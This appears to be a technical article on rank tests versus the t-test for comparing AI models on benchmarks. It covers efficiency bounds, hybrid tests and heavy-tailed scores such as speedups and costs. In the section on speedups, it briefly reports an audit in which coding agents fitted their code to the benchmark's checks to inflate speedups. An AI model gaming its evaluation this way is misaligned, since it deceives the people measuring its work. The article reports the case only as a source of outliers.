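The smoothness conditions are usually harmless. Hallin and colleagues ask for a density whose location score, −f′/f, has a finite average square.

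The **i.i.d.** condition matters for power as well as validity. If items come in clusters, the standard errors of the average difference and the average weight both change, possibly by different factors. If the factors differ, the ARE changes too, and the theorem sets no lower bound for it. Right-or-wrong marks violate the **density** condition.

Symmetry makes the signed-rank test valid and also connects it to h. In a large sample, a difference x gets the weight Φ⁻¹(F(|x|)) with the sign of x, which equals h(x) when the distribution is symmetric. The two-sample version doesn't need symmetry.

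#### Why the location shift matters

Suppose most items show no difference between the models on average, but a small fraction strongly favour A. The theorem doesn't cover this alternative, because the shape of the distribution changes.

*Another Argument in Favour of Wilcoxon's Signed Rank Test* (2013) derives efficacies for such a mixture when the ordinary differences are standard normal and the exceptional ones follow another normal distribution. The fraction of exceptional items replaces θ and shrinks like 1/√n. If the exceptional differences have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the formulas give an ARE of 1.19 for the Wilcoxon test relative to the t-test. Raising their mean to 3 lowers the ARE to 0.33, far below Hodges and Lehmann's lower bound. The Wilcoxon weights are bounded, so a very large gain on a few items counts for little more than a moderately large one.

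The ARE of the normal-scores test relative to the t-test can also fall below its floor of 1. Suppose the ordinary differences have a Laplace distribution with standard deviation 1 and the exceptional ones lie close to 5. Each exceptional item adds about 5 to the sum in the t statistic, but only about 3.34 to the sum of normal scores. The ARE is (3.34/5)², or 0.45, so the normal-scores test needs more than twice as many items as the t-test. If the whole Laplace distribution shifted slightly instead, the normal-scores test would need fewer items than the t-test.

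According to van Zwet, Lehmann questioned the reliance on shifts in 1953, before the theorem existed. He argued that people who need distribution-free methods seldom know the alternative precisely, and suggested studying other typical departures from the null hypothesis. One of these replaces the distribution function F with Fᵃ, where a is greater than 1. For a = 2, the better model's scores are distributed like the higher of two independent draws from the other model's distribution. For any fixed a, the power of a two-sample rank test is the same for every continuous F, and statisticians can calculate it exactly at any sample size.

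#### Small effects

The restriction to small shifts keeps the cases where the choice of test matters, which are gaps of a few standard errors. If one model is far ahead, almost any test will reject on a large benchmark. However, ranking tests by ARE may not agree with other ways of comparing them.

One alternative is Bahadur efficiency, which keeps the gap fixed and compares how fast the tests' p-values shrink as the sample grows. Jones and Sethuraman (1978), in *Bahadur Efficiencies of the Student's t-Tests*, found that the t statistic is strictly less efficient than the normal-scores statistic by this measure, even when the data are normal, as the t-test assumes. This is because they calculated the t-test's p-value as the highest probability of a t statistic at least as extreme under any symmetric distribution (or, for two samples, under any distribution at all). The t-test therefore loses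 the benefit of assuming normal data, while the rank test has the same null distribution in every case.

#### Large samples

An ARE of 1 means that the ratio of sample sizes tends to 1, but one test could still need a few more items than the other. The number of extra items is called the deficiency, which Hodges and Lehmann introduced in 1970. They asked how large it is for the normal-scores test with normal data.

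In the one-sample problem, which includes paired differences, the deficiency of the normal scores test relative to the t-test is ½ log log n plus a term that stays bounded. The growing part is about 1 item when n is 1,000 and 1.3 when n is a million. With two independent samples, the growing part is log log n, twice as much. Bickel and van Zwet (1976), in *Asymptotic Expansions for the Power of Distributionfree Tests in the Two-Sample Problem*, derived the approximations to power behind the two-sample result. At large n, an analyst who uses normal scores on data that turn out to be normal loses almost nothing relative to the t-test.

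The theorem does not cover small samples. It takes a limit for each density separately and gives no number of items beyond which the normal-scores test is at least as powerful as the t-test for every density. With five paired differences, for example, a two-sided t-test sometimes rejects at the 5% level, but no two-sided signed-rank test can.

### What the theorem compares

The theorem compares the normal-scores test only with the t-test, so it doesn't prove that the normal-scores test is the best rank test. With logistic data, for which the Wilcoxon weights are optimal, the ARE relative to the t-test is 1.05 for normal scores and 1.10 for Wilcoxon.

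The difference between the two rank tests can be much larger. Hodges and Lehmann showed in 1961 that the ARE of the Wilcoxon test relative to the normal-scores test can come as close as one likes to 6/π, or 1.91, but cannot exceed it. In the most extreme cases, the normal-scores test needs almost twice as many items as the Wilcoxon test. There is no limit in the other direction, and for some densities the Wilcoxon test needs many times more items than the normal-scores test. The normal-scores test can therefore perform poorly against another rank test even though its ARE relative to the t-test is never below 1.

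The 6/π bound also implies that when the Wilcoxon test is far more efficient than the t-test, the normal-scores test is too. Hallin and colleagues point out that the ARE of normal scores relative to the t-test equals its ARE relative to Wilcoxon multiplied by Wilcoxon's ARE relative to the t-test. The first factor is at least π/6, or about 0.524. If the Wilcoxon test is 100 times as efficient as the t-test for some density with finite variance, the normal-scores test must be at least 52 times as efficient as the t-test.

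The lower bound of 1 also holds beyond single scores. Paindaveine adapted Gastwirth and Wolff's argument to vectors and to tests of dependence over time. Deb and colleagues compare rank tests with Hotelling's T², the multivariate counterpart of the t-test, for two samples of vectors. Each vector could hold several marks for one answer. They define ranks by matching the observations to a fixed grid of points to minimize the total squared distance. With a Gaussian reference distribution, the ARE is at least 1 if the components are independent or if the distribution is elliptically symmetric, meaning that its density is constant on concentric ellipsoids.

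The ARE compares only the power of two tests, assuming that both reject a true null hypothesis at the same rate, so validity requires a separate argument in all these settings. Deb and colleagues prove that the null distribution of their rank tests is the same for all continuous data distributions at every sample size, whereas their efficiency bounds hold only in the limit. The permutation test that flips the signs of the raw paired differences is also exactly valid, without using ranks. Van Zwet reports that with normal data, the number of extra observations such a test needs to match the t-test's power tends to zero as the sample grows. The normal-scores test's advantage over this permutation test is its power against small shifts when the differences are not normal.

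## Which reference density works best when tails are heavy?

When tails are heavy, the normal-scores test is still guaranteed to be at least as efficient as the t-test in large samples, but several other rank tests are more efficient than either. This is because they give less weight to the most extreme differences, which carry little information about the centre of a heavy-tailed distribution.

### Efficiency relative to the t-test

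Hallin and Paindaveine (2002), in *Optimal tests for multivariate location based on interdirections and pseudo-Mahalanobis ranks*, extended signed-rank tests to vectors and derived their AREs. For single scores, their formula amounts to

ARE (relative to t) = σ² × I(f) × ρ²

Here σ² is the variance of the differences under the true density f, and I(f) is the Fisher information, the average of the squared location score −f′/f. The correlation between the location scores of f and the reference density g at the same relative rank is ρ. The product σ² × I(f) is the highest ARE that a rank test can reach on data from f, and ρ² is the fraction of that maximum that a test based on g reaches.

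The normal and Student t rows below contain Hallin and Paindaveine's values. The logistic and Laplace rows follow from the formula.

| True density of the differences | Normal scores | Wilcoxon | Sign test | Student t scores (3 df) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.637 | 0.820 | 1.000 |
| Logistic | 1.047 | 1.097 | 0.822 | 1.042 | 1.097 |
| Student t, 6 df | 1.093 | 1.164 | 0.879 | 1.124 | 1.167 |
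| Laplace | 1.273 | 1.500 | 2.000 | 1.621 | 2.000 |
| Student t, 3 df | 1.639 | 1.900 | 1.621 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

(df = degrees of freedom; fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails.)

Suppose the differences follow the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the t-test needs 1,000 items to detect a small gap. The normal-scores test needs 1,000/1.639, or about 610. The Wilcoxon test needs about 526, and the test with Student t scores, which uses the correct reference density, needs 500. Most of the reduction comes from replacing the t-test with any of these rank tests, but the Wilcoxon test still needs 84 fewer items than the normal-scores test. If the differences are normal instead, and the t-test again needs 1,000 items, the Wilcoxon test needs about 1,047, the test with Student t scores about 1,220 and the sign test about 1,571.

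The correlation ρ is the same whichever of the two densities is the true one, so swapping the reference and true densities doesn't change the share of efficiency lost. For example, normal scores on Student t data with 3 degrees of freedom reach 1.639 out of a possible 2, or 82%, and Student t scores on normal data also reach 82%. Of the four tests in this table, the Student t scores have the best worst case, keeping at least 81% of the possible efficiency in every row. The Wilcoxon test keeps about 95% or more in every row except Laplace, where it keeps 75%.

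These figures are for large samples, but simulations with moderate samples support the same conclusion. Hallin and Paindaveine drew 2,500 samples of 200 two-dimensional observations and tested for a shift at the 5% level. The table shows how often each test detected a shift of 0.12 in both coordinates.

| Test | Normal data | Student t data, 3 df |
|---|---|---|
| Hotelling's T² (the multivariate t-test) | 59% | 27% |
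| Normal scores | 59% | 37% |
| Wilcoxon type | 59% | 38% |
| Sign | 49% | 42% |
| Student t scores, 3 df | 51% | 46% |

The sign test does better here than in the table of AREs because its efficiency rises with the number of dimensions. On Student t data, its ARE is 1.62 for single scores and 2.00 for pairs of scores.

### How much better than normal scores can the Wilcoxon test be?

Hallin and colleagues calculated the asymptotic relative efficiency (ARE) of the Wilcoxon test relative to normal scores across the Student t family. The Wilcoxon test is more efficient up to 15 degrees of freedom and less efficient from 16 upwards. The ARE is 1.16 at 3 degrees of freedom, 1.24 at 2 and 1.41 at 1, which is the Cauchy distribution. The variance is infinite at 1 and 2 degrees of freedom.

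Hodges and Lehmann showed that this ratio is at most 6/π, or about 1.91. The short proof uses the formula for a rank test's efficacy, which is the average of J′(F(X)) f(X), divided by the standard deviation of the weights.

1. For the Wilcoxon test, J′ is constant, and the efficacy is √12 ∫f².
2. For normal scores, J′(u) = 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(u)), where φ is the standard normal density. This slope is smallest in the middle, at u = ½, where it equals √(2π). The weights have standard deviation 1, so the efficacy is at least √(2π) ∫f².
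3. The ARE is the squared ratio of the efficacies, so it cannot exceed 12/(2π) = 6/π.

The ratio comes close to this limit when nearly all of ∫f² comes from the middle of the distribution, where the normal scores rise most slowly. Hodges and Lehmann used densities that follow the normal curve near the centre and then stretch the rest into very long, thin tails. Hallin and colleagues report that, as the stretching increases without bound, the ratio approaches 1.88 if the normal part extends 0.2 standard deviations on each side of the centre. It approaches 1.46 if the normal part extends one standard deviation and only 1.04 if it extends two. A ratio close to 1.91 therefore requires a narrow central peak with most of the differences far outside it.

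Normal scores are more efficient than the Wilcoxon test when tails are very light. For a density proportional to exp(−|x|¹⁰⁰), which is almost flat between −1 and 1 and then drops sharply, the Wilcoxon test has an ARE of 0.34 relative to normal scores, so it needs nearly three times as many items.

Weights that fall toward the top ranks can bring much larger gains than the Wilcoxon weights. The weights for a Cauchy reference density are sin(2π(u − ½)), which rise until u = ¾ and return to zero at the top rank. According to Hallin and colleagues, the ARE of a test with these weights can approach 2π²/3 (about 6.6) relative to the Wilcoxon test and 4π (about 12.6) relative to normal scores. The ARE gets near these limits only when the tails are extremely heavy.

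A heavy-tailed reference density can be useful even when it doesn't match the data closely. *One-Step R-Estimation in Linear Models with Stable Errors* (2012) studies rank-weighted estimators when the errors follow stable distributions. The tail index of these distributions is 2 for the normal and 1 for the Cauchy, and the variance is infinite for every index below 2. The estimator with weights designed for an index of 1.4 was more efficient than least absolute deviations, the counterpart of the sign test, at every index from 1 to 2.

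### Only the Gaussian reference density has a floor of 1

On normal data, σ² × I(f) equals 1, so the ARE of any rank test relative to the t-test is ρ². This is 1 if the reference density is Gaussian and below 1 otherwise, so a rank test with any other reference density is less efficient than the t-test on normal data.

The ARE of the Wilcoxon test is never below 0.864, but the ARE of some other tests can be arbitrarily close to zero. The sign test's ARE is 4σ²f(0)², which approaches zero if the differences form two clusters, one on each side of zero, with almost nothing in between. The ARE of the test with Student t scores can also be arbitrarily close to zero, because its weights decrease in the tails.

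If each item has several scores, the floor also depends on how the test defines ranks. *Approach to Degeneracy and the Efficiency of Some Multivariate Tests* (Bhattacharyya and Johnson, 1968) gives a distribution for which the ARE of one multivariate normal-scores test relative to Hotelling's T² is arbitrarily close to zero in some direction. Hallin and Paindaveine instead rank observations by their distance from the centre. Under elliptical symmetry, their normal-scores test has a floor of 1 in any number of dimensions, while the floor of their Wilcoxon version tends to 0.648 as the number of dimensions grows. *Multivariate Distribution-Free Nonparametric Testing* (2025) describes a signed-rank test that matches observations to a reference distribution. In several settings, its floor is 1 with a Gaussian reference distribution and 0.864 with a uniform one.

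### Hybrid tests that combine ranks with the average

Zhou and colleagues found a way to use any reference density without doing worse than the classical test. They test whether a time series has a unit root. In the simplest case, each value's distance from a fixed level is b times the previous distance plus a random shock. The null hypothesis is that b = 1, which means the series has a unit root and every shock moves it permanently. If b is slightly below 1, the series slowly returns to the fixed level.

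The classical alternative is a test that Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock published in 1996. In large samples, it uses the running total of the shocks, whose final value is proportional to their average. The hybrid test also uses the running total of the weights that the reference density assigns to the shocks' ranks. Zhou and colleagues explain the gain in power by comparing the information in the two tests.

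1. In the large-sample limit, the hybrid test rejects when the likelihood ratio based on both running totals is high. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test of the same size based on these two totals is more powerful against the alternative that the analyst chose in advance.
2. The 1996 test is the likelihood ratio test based on the ordinary running total alone.
3. Any test that uses only the ordinary total is also one of the tests available to someone who has both totals. The 1996 test therefore cannot be more powerful than the hybrid test against the chosen alternative.

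A poor reference density makes the ranks less informative, but the likelihood ratio adjusts for this through a coefficient, λ, on the part of the rank information that the ordinary total lacks. If the reference density is correct, λ = 1. Corollary 4.1 in the paper states that the hybrid test is more powerful than the 1996 test for any suitably smooth reference density with finite variance. The exception is Gaussian shocks, for which the two are equally powerful. (The argument from extra information only proves "at least as powerful", because the ranks add nothing if λ happens to be zero.)

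The result assumes that the shocks are i.i.d. with finite variance and a smooth, positive density. Finite variance ensures that the running totals approach Brownian motion, the random path that the whole analysis relies on. The series may have further autocorrelation if a model with a fixed number of lags describes it. The analyst must also estimate λ, which depends on the unknown true density through a quantity called the cross-information. Estimating this single number is easier than estimating a whole density but still requires nonparametric methods.

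To avoid that step, the simulations used a simplified test that sets λ to 1. The corollary doesn't cover this version. The evidence that it is always at least as powerful as the 1996 test comes only from simulations with a Gaussian reference density. With 2,500 observations, the simplified test with Gaussian weights was as powerful as the 1996 test on Gaussian shocks and more powerful on the other distributions tried. Its advantage grew as the tails became heavier.

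The table shows how often the simplified test rejected a true null hypothesis at the nominal 5% level, over 20,000 simulated series per setting. The infinite-variance rows use Gaussian weights.

| Distribution of the shocks | 2,500 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions that meet the assumptions | 4.9–5.1% | about 4.0–4.5% |
| Student t, 2 df (infinite variance) | 4.8% | 3.7% |
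| Cauchy (infinite variance) | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Stable, tail index 0.5 (infinite variance) | 3.7% | 2.4% |

When the variance was infinite, the test rejected too rarely but was still much more powerful than the competing tests. With only 100 observations, the older Dickey–Fuller test was sometimes more powerful when b was well below 1, but it lost this advantage by about 200 observations.

Zhou and colleagues warn that the hybrid test gains power but is valid for a narrower class of models than the 1996 test, and that it may lose validity outside that class. So although it uses ranks, it doesn't have the exact protection of an ordinary rank test.

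### The same idea for paired differences

The unit-root argument has a simple counterpart for paired differences between two models' scores. This counterpart is an inference from the large-sample properties of the two statistics, not a theorem from Zhou and colleagues.

Suppose the differences are i.i.d. with a symmetric density and finite variance, and a small shift θ moves them all. Let T₁ be the average difference and T₂ a signed-rank statistic, each scaled to have variance 1 when θ = 0. Both are approximately normal in large samples, with a correlation r. If the shift raises the mean of T₁ by some amount, it raises the mean of T₂ by q times that amount, where q² is the ARE of the rank test relative to the t-test. The combination aT₁ + bT₂, where a and b are now the weights on the two statistics, has an ARE relative to the t-test of

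(a + bq)² / (a² + 2abr + b²)

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the t-test, with an ARE of 1, so the best combination cannot have an ARE below 1. Maximising over a and b gives

ARE (best combination) = 1 + (q − r)² / (1 − r²)

with weights in the ratio a : b = (1 − qr) : (q − r). The floor of 1 now holds for every reference density. On normal data, q = r whatever the reference density, so the best combination ignores the ranks.

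| True density | Average alone | Wilcoxon alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.955 | 1 |
| Laplace | 1 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Student t, 3 df | 1 | 1.90 | 1.96 |

In the Laplace and Student t rows, the average gets a small negative weight. This reduces the contribution of the most extreme differences, so the combination resembles a test with falling weights.

To use the best combination, the analyst must estimate σ, r and q. Estimating σ and r is easy, since r is the correlation between the differences and their signed weights. Estimating q is difficult because it depends on the true density, and for the Wilcoxon test it requires an estimate of ∫f². The floor holds only for the correct weights. Applying the best weights for Student t data with 3 degrees of freedom to normal data would give an ARE of 0.92.

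The test can still be valid when the analyst estimates the weights. If the analyst calculates a and b from only the absolute differences, flipping the signs doesn't change them, so the 2ⁿ sign patterns give an exact test under the same conditions as for any signed-rank test.

According to *A general procedure to combine estimators* (2014), Laplace considered combining the mean and the median to estimate the centre of a distribution. He found that the mean alone is best for normal data, and that for other distributions the best weights depend on the unknown distribution. The 2014 paper estimates these weights from the data. On normal data, its combined estimator was almost as accurate as the mean.

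### Estimating the reference density from the data

An analyst could also estimate the whole density and use the estimate as the reference. In large samples, this could achieve the values in the "best possible" column of the first table for any smooth symmetric density. Fortunati (2026), in *The Symmetric Location Problem*, explains why not knowing the density makes no difference in the limit. The location score of a symmetric density is an odd function, which takes opposite values at equal distances on either side of the centre. Small changes in the shape of a symmetric density correspond to even functions, which take equal values at those points. Odd and even functions are uncorrelated under a symmetric density, so uncertainty about the shape removes no information about the centre.

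Zhou and colleagues tried an estimated density in their simplified test. With 2,500 observations, the test had slightly less power than it did with the true density, and for Student t shocks with 3 degrees of freedom the loss was barely noticeable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the loss disappears in large samples. They also note that errors in the estimated density do not invalidate the test, because the weights still average zero over the ranks.

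The location score is much harder to estimate from a small benchmark. It equals −f′/f, so the analyst must estimate both the density and its slope, then divide the slope by the density, even in the tails, where there are few observations. Zhou and colleagues used a kernel estimate, which places a small normal curve on each observation and adds the curves up. Their rule sets the standard deviation of each curve at 0.22σ for 2,500 observations and 0.42σ for 100. For Student t data with 3 degrees of freedom, 0.42σ is nearly the distance from the centre to the upper quartile, so the estimate blurs the central peak. Isolated observations in the tails also produce separate bumps. The estimated location score has opposite signs on the two sides of each bump, so the weights of the highest ranks can jump between positive and negative values.

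For paired differences, the analyst can keep the test exactly valid by estimating a symmetric density from the absolute sizes alone. A poor estimate can still reduce power, and the table of AREs shows that even a perfect one may add little. On Student t data with 3 degrees of freedom, a test that used the exact density would need 95 items where the Wilcoxon test needs 100. On Laplace data it would need 75, but so would the sign test, which requires no density estimate. With few items, the analyst could use the absolute sizes to choose among a handful of fixed reference densities, which requires only a rough judgement of how heavy the tails are.

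## Do benchmark scores have heavy tails?

Rank tests offer the largest gains when paired differences have heavy tails, so their value for AI evaluation depends on whether real scores produce such differences. This varies by kind of score, even within one run. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that operate a desktop computer. For each task, it records a partial score between 0 and 1, whether the agent completed the task exactly, the time it took and the cost of the model calls. The first two have fixed limits, while time and cost can grow until somebody stops the run.

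| Kind of score | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 or 1 |
| Partial credit or a mark | a fixed range, such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 5 |
| Running time, tokens or cost | 0 upwards, unless the benchmark sets a limit |
| Speedup (old running time divided by new) | above 0, with no upper limit |
| Perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text) | 1 upwards, with no upper limit |
| R² (how well predictions fit measurements) | at most 1, with no lower limit |
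| Money earned | profits and losses, often with no fixed limit |

If every score lies between 0 and 1, every paired difference lies between −1 and 1, so the variance of the differences cannot exceed 1. The strongest argument for rank tests is that the t-test loses all its power against small shifts when the variance is infinite. That argument therefore doesn't apply to the first two kinds.

### With right-or-wrong items, all the rank tests are the same

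On a right-or-wrong item, the paired difference is 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Without the zeros, only the discordant items remain, which just one of the models answered correctly. Their differences all tie and share one weight w, so the test statistic is w times the number of items that A alone got right. The reference density changes w but not the p-value. The result is always the sign test on the discordant items, which is also known as McNemar's test. If A alone is right on b items and B alone on c, the large-sample version is

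z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, of which A alone gets 60 right and B alone gets 40.

| Test | Statistic | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, normal approximation | z = 20/√100 = 2.00 | 0.046 |
| Paired t-test | t = 0.04/0.0199 = 2.01 | 0.045 |
| McNemar, exact (sign test) | 60 wins out of 100 | 0.057 |

The t-test is also almost the same test. For right-or-wrong items, t = z√((n − 1)/(n − z²)), so t rises whenever z does and nearly equals it on a reasonably large benchmark. The 400 items on which the models agree have almost no effect on t.

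The exact test is the only one of the three that doesn't reject at the 5% level, because wins come in whole numbers. If the models are equally good and disagree on 100 items, a split of 60–40 or wider occurs 5.7% of the time and a split of 61–39 or wider 3.5% of the time. The exact test rejects only at 61–39 or wider. The other two also reject at 60–40, so their false positive rate is 5.7%, slightly above the nominal 5%.

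Researchers sometimes run McNemar's test without naming it. In *CARE*, Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to suggest replies to counsellors on a crisis chat line. One of their measures scores a suggested reply 1 if it uses the same support strategy as the counsellor's real reply, and 0 otherwise. They compared models on this measure with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which for such scores is the sign test, and therefore McNemar's test.

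### Speedups, costs and lengths

Speedups have a long right tail. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents repeatedly modify their own programs, and in some steps they must make the code faster. Among correct solutions, the median speedup was 3.71×, the 90th percentile 13.3× and the maximum 215×. The quartiles, 2.08× and 7.21×, roughly fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the speedup is normal, with a standard deviation of about 0.92. That distribution would put the 90th percentile at 12.1×, close to the observed value, but would produce a speedup of 215× or more only about once in 190,000 draws.

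Some extreme speedups are not real improvements. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) describes an audit of speedups far larger than any verified result. The agents had studied how the benchmark checked the program and then fitted the code to those checks. Ranks limit the influence of such a score, but the score still counts as a win.

Costs vary even more. *TraceLab* (2026) analyses 4,265 real coding sessions, each containing one or more user requests. The agent answers each request in a series of steps.

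| Cost per | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | $9.70 | $0.61 | $13.40 | $178 | 292 |
| Request | $1.01 | $0.33 | $2.44 | $9.33 | 28 |
| Step | $0.11 | $0.07 | $0.20 | $0.72 | 10 |

The most expensive 1% of sessions account for at least 18% of all spending. A benchmark task resembles a request more than a session, since people can leave sessions open for days and keep adding work. But response times for requests also vary widely, with a median of 38 seconds and a 99th percentile of 44 minutes.

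In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 programming problems of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Averaged over models and runs, token use was about 7 million higher on the problem that took the most tokens than on the one that took the fewest, and its distribution had a heavy right tail.

Pairing doesn't necessarily remove these tails. It cancels difficulty that adds the same amount to both models' scores, but the models' costs tend to differ by a factor. If B costs 1.5 times as much as A on every task, the difference is $0.10 on a task where A costs $0.20 and $10 on a task where A costs $20. The paired differences then have the same long tail as the costs.

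A model's answers to the same question can vary widely in length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 chat prompts. The 99th percentile of length was on average 10.8 times the median, and the average skewness was 3.1 (a symmetric distribution has 0). The paper also fitted several distributions to each prompt's answer lengths. A log-t distribution, in which the logarithm follows a Student t distribution, passed a goodness-of-fit test for 93% of prompts, against 60% for the lognormal. The log-t distribution has such heavy tails that its mean is infinite. However, 100 answers per prompt give little information about the far tail, and in practice a token limit keeps the mean finite.

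*Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also describes output lengths as heavy-tailed, but on weaker evidence. On six selected prompts from mathematics, coding and long-document tasks, the longest of 100 answers was 2.0 to 4.0 times the median length. An exponential distribution, which statisticians don't count as heavy-tailed, would give a ratio of about 7.5.

Token limits replace the tail of the answer-length distribution with many equal values. In the experiments of *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), the median answer of the two main models was just over 5,000 tokens, but 12% to 14% of answers reached the limit of 16,384, so the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles all equalled the limit. When both models reach the limit on an item, the paired difference is zero, however long the answers would otherwise have been.

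Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so adding 1 to the loss multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7. A moderate spread of losses can therefore produce perplexities with a long right tail. Astrin and colleagues justify the Wilcoxon test partly by calling their measures non-normal, but for perplexity they report only averages, such as 3.34 against 3.52 in Hebrew, so we can't tell how long the tail is.

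Percentiles can't show whether the variance is infinite, because that depends on how fast the probability of exceeding x falls as x grows. If the probability falls like x^(−α), the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. Between the 90th and 99th percentiles of session costs in *TraceLab*, it falls at a rate that matches an α of about 0.9, which would make even the mean infinite. But a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.4 on the log scale fits the same percentiles about as well, and its variance is finite.

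### Rare failures of agents

Agents' quality scores can have a long lower tail, because a run occasionally goes badly wrong. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one agent about 100 times on each of 12 long tasks. They used the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is 1 for perfectly normal data, to measure how close each task's scores were to a normal distribution. W ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. The lowest value came from a task with a long lower tail of failed runs, while on another task scores piled up below a ceiling. Any departure from normality can lower W, so a low value alone doesn't indicate heavy tails.

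W is close to ρ², the squared correlation between the data and their normal scores. The proof of the Chernoff–Savage theorem shows that the normal-scores test has an ARE of at least 1/ρ² relative to the t-test. If two agents' scores on the first task had this shape and differed by a pure shift, the normal-scores test would need at least about a third fewer runs than the t-test. But these scores vary across repeated runs of one task, while a benchmark comparison depends on how paired differences vary across items.

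An unbounded score makes rare failures more damaging. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the distances of galaxies and scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect result but has no lower limit. They excluded runs with an R² below about −7.5 as extreme, which removed 7 of the 1,647 completed runs. They point out that rare but severe failures inflate the variance far more than their frequency would suggest, because variance is calculated from squared deviations. Excluding these runs makes the averages more stable but hides a difference between the models, since six of the seven came from the smallest of the three.

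### How one task can carry a third of a score

The choice of average can create or remove a heavy tail. For speedups of 0.1× and 1,000×, the arithmetic mean is about 500, the geometric mean is 10 and the harmonic mean is 0.2. *GSO* (2025), a benchmark of software-optimisation tasks, uses this pair to show that a huge speedup can hide a severe slowdown in a geometric mean. It favours the harmonic mean because large speedups barely raise it, while slowdowns lower it sharply.

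Punishing slowdowns has its own problem. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-fficiency, which has 498 tasks. On each task, the benchmark divides the speedup from the agent's code by the speedup from an expert's code. It then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios:

score = 498 / Σ (1/rᵢ)

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent matches the expert's speedup and 0.5 if the agent doubles it. Beating the expert rather than matching it can lower the sum by at most 1 per task. Any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001, which adds 1,000.

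The Claude Opus 4.5 submission had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task, which added 746 to the sum. Its score of 0.225 implies a sum of about 2,213, so that task accounted for about a third of it (33.6%, according to the audit). Without that task, the score would have been about 0.34. Across eight submissions, the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum.

The reciprocals cannot exceed 1,000, so their variance is finite. But most are near 1, so a few in the hundreds affect the average much as a heavy tail would. When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, six of the eight submissions changed rank, and the Claude Opus 4.5 submission fell from first to third.

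*Accelerate Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by treating failed or slower programs as unchanged. Its score is the average share of running time that the agent removes, where a speedup of s removes a share of 1 − 1/s. A 2× speedup scores 0.5 and a 215× speedup scores 0.995. The choice of average still affects which model ranks first. Hy4-Preview had the highest geometric-mean speedup (2.13×), while GPT-6 Astra had the highest score.

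### Mixing easy and hard items

Heavy tails can arise even when the noise on every item is normal. Suppose the paired difference on item i is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σᵢ, and σᵢ varies between items. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a scale mixture of normals. Its kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, is

3 × E[σ⁴] / (E[σ²])²

The average of σ⁴ is at least the square of the average of σ², so the mixture's kurtosis is at least 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. It equals 3 only if all items have the same spread.

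For example, suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 1 on the 90% of items that are easy and 5 on the 10% that are hard. The overall variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, and the kurtosis is 16.5. On a benchmark of 500 such items, about 7 differences would lie more than four overall standard deviations from zero, whereas a normal distribution would produce about one such difference in every 30 benchmarks of that size.

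If all the differences shift by the same small amount, the asymptotic relative efficiency (ARE) compared with the t-test is 2.1 for the normal scores test, 2.4 for the Wilcoxon test and 1.8 for the sign test. The Wilcoxon test would need about 415 items to match the power of a t-test with 1,000. If the gap between the models is instead five times as large on the hard items, the Wilcoxon test's ARE falls to about 1.6, because the hard items then carry more information about the gap.

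A continuous range of spreads can produce even heavier tails. If 1/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom across items, the mixture is a Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, up to a change of scale. With ν = 2, the mixture's variance is infinite, even though each item's noise is normal.

Real items do differ in spread. Bai and colleagues found that problems that used the most tokens also varied most from run to run. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on optimising small programs, reports standard deviations of the log speedup from near 0 to 1.7 across groups of repeated runs. It compares models with a sign-flip test, which doesn't require equal spreads.

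Bounded scores can have a milder version of the same effect. If two models get nearly the same partial credit on most items and very different credit on a few, the distribution of the differences has a sharp central peak and wide shoulders. Rank tests can then be more efficient than the t-test, even though no difference exceeds 1.

### What heavy tails do to the t-test

If the differences are symmetric about zero, heavy tails usually make the t-test reject too rarely. In the earlier example, the differences on the eight tasks had absolute sizes of 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 40. Suppose the models are equally good, so that all 256 patterns of signs are equally likely. The t-statistic is largest when all eight signs are positive, but even then it is only 1.65. The t-test requires 2.36 to reject, so it never does. If the largest difference is 7 instead of 40, the t-test rejects for 16 of the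 256 patterns, or 6.25%. Once the largest difference exceeds about 20, the t-test cannot reject even if one model wins every task.

If the variance is finite, the central limit theorem applies, and adding items eventually keeps a few of them from dominating the sum. The sum of n differences then typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to √n. If the tail probability falls like x^(−α), the largest of n differences grows roughly like n^(1/α). When α is below 2, this is faster than √n, so a few items continue to dominate the sum on a benchmark of any size.

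Even when the variance is finite, an average may be unreliable at realistic sample sizes. The lognormal distribution that fits the session costs in *TraceLab* has a standard deviation about 18 times its mean. The average of 1,000 sessions would have a standard error of 56% of the true mean, and its distribution would still be far from normal.

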